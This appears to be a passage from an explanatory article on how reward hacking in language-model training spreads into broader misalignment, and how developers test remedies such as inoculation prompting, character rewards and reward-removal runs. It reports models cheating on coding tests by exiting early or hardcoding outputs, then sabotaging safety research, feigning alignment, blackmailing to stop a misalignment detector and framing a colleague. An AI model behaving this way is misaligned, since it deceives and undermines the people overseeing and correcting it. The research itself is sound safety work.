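OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made these changes together, a drop in mentions of goblins wouldn't show which change caused it. Training one model without the reward on unfiltered data, and another with the reward on filtered data, would help separate the effects. If the first model still mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy setting, the example answers in its data would be spreading the habit. If the second did, the reward would be spreading it directly.

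### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Cheating learned in one domain can also lead to more serious misbehaviour in others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated situations. The models reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged AI safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

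Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect. The model could still earn the reward by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran, or by writing a program that recognised each test input and printed the expected output. The instructions included hints about these methods. They trained the model with GRPO for 24 steps, five times for each condition.

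They then tested each model's behaviour in settings that had nothing to do with passing tests:

- An automated auditor held long conversations designed to provoke misconduct, and a judge scored them on eight measures.
- The model learned that a new system would soon be able to detect misaligned behaviour, and had a chance to stop it through blackmail.
- The model, acting as a trading assistant, could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

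Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never discovered the cheats. Models trained in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed also ended up less misaligned than the cheating models. This is much stronger causal evidence than OpenAI's accounts provide, because the researchers changed the environment and repeated each run.

The control would be weak if the tests in the closed version were still wrong. Honest programs could rarely pass them, so most groups would have zero reward variance and the policy would barely change. The experiment would then compare a model that learned to cheat with one that learned almost nothing. A third version, with correct tests and no loopholes, would show whether ordinary learning affects misconduct.

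### What reduced the spread

Developers can't find and close every loophole. MacDiarmid and colleagues had most success with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but seems less likely to connect cheating with misconduct in general. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained this way scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

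Researchers disagree about how reliable inoculation prompting is. Golechha and colleagues built a separate public version of the experiment and found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. The difference in results could be due to the model, the environment or the wording of the prompt. Running both groups' prompts on both sets of models would help to identify the cause.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the same message before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated views were therefore a poor guide to how its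 behaviour would change in training. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it.

### Adding a reward for good character

Another idea is to reward good behaviour in the same run. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained copies of the model to follow a short set of principles, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained the original and the copies on coding tasks that the model could cheat on.

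The original model's rate of cheating on one held-out set of coding problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent. It rose only slightly on two other tests that also invited cheating, a second coding test and a set of short written tasks with exploitable scoring rules. The copies with character training also learned to cheat on code, although they still cheated less than the original on the written tasks. Mixing in a reward for following the principles did not reduce the cheating.

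The researchers ran the training with and without the second reward, a test that OpenAI's accounts lack. The result shows that an opposing reward doesn't necessarily cancel a harmful one. One likely reason is that the two rewards applied to different prompts, so a reward for honesty in conversation couldn't lower the advantage of a cheating program.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in their ordinary form. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 per cent of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8 per cent. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code but barely for ordinary ones.

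The penalty may have kept the behaviour from spreading. OpenAI's Nerdy reward had no similar penalty for answers in other styles, so it couldn't discourage goblins there. But mathematical wording is unusually easy to recognise, which may also have limited the spread. Only a run without the penalty would show how much difference it made.

### Removing one reward at a time

A removal test needs a checkpoint from before the fault appeared. The developer continues training from it several times, once with all the rewards and once without each reward in turn, keeping the prompts and settings the same. The measure must be something none of the rewards scores, such as a count of goblin mentions or a separate sycophancy test.

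With GRPO, if two unrelated rewards vary equally within a group, dropping one makes the other's contribution to the advantage 41 per cent larger. An improvement could then come from the stronger remaining reward rather than the absence of the one removed. To separate the two explanations, the developer can add a run that keeps the suspected reward but randomly shuffles its values among the rollouts in each group. The reward then varies as much as before but no longer favours any particular behaviour.

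One run per condition isn't enough to tell whether removing a reward has an effect. Even if it has none, the run without the reward has an even chance of looking better. With three runs per condition, the chance that all three without the reward beat all three with it is 1 in 20, and with five it is 1 in 252. Testing five rewards with three runs per condition takes 18 runs, three with all the rewards and three with each one removed. That is practical for a small model or a short training stage, but not for a large model.

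A developer can start with the audit that OpenAI used on the goblins, which takes less compute because it needs no training, only saved rollouts with a separate score for each reward. The developer sorts the rollouts for each prompt by whether they show the unwanted behaviour, then checks which rewards give higher scores to the rollouts that do. This narrows the list of possible causes, so the training runs can concentrate on one or two rewards. The audit can miss a reward that causes the behaviour only by weakening another reward, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. To catch such a reward, the developer also has to check which rewards score the behaviour lower, and whether their influence has shrunk since the last good model.
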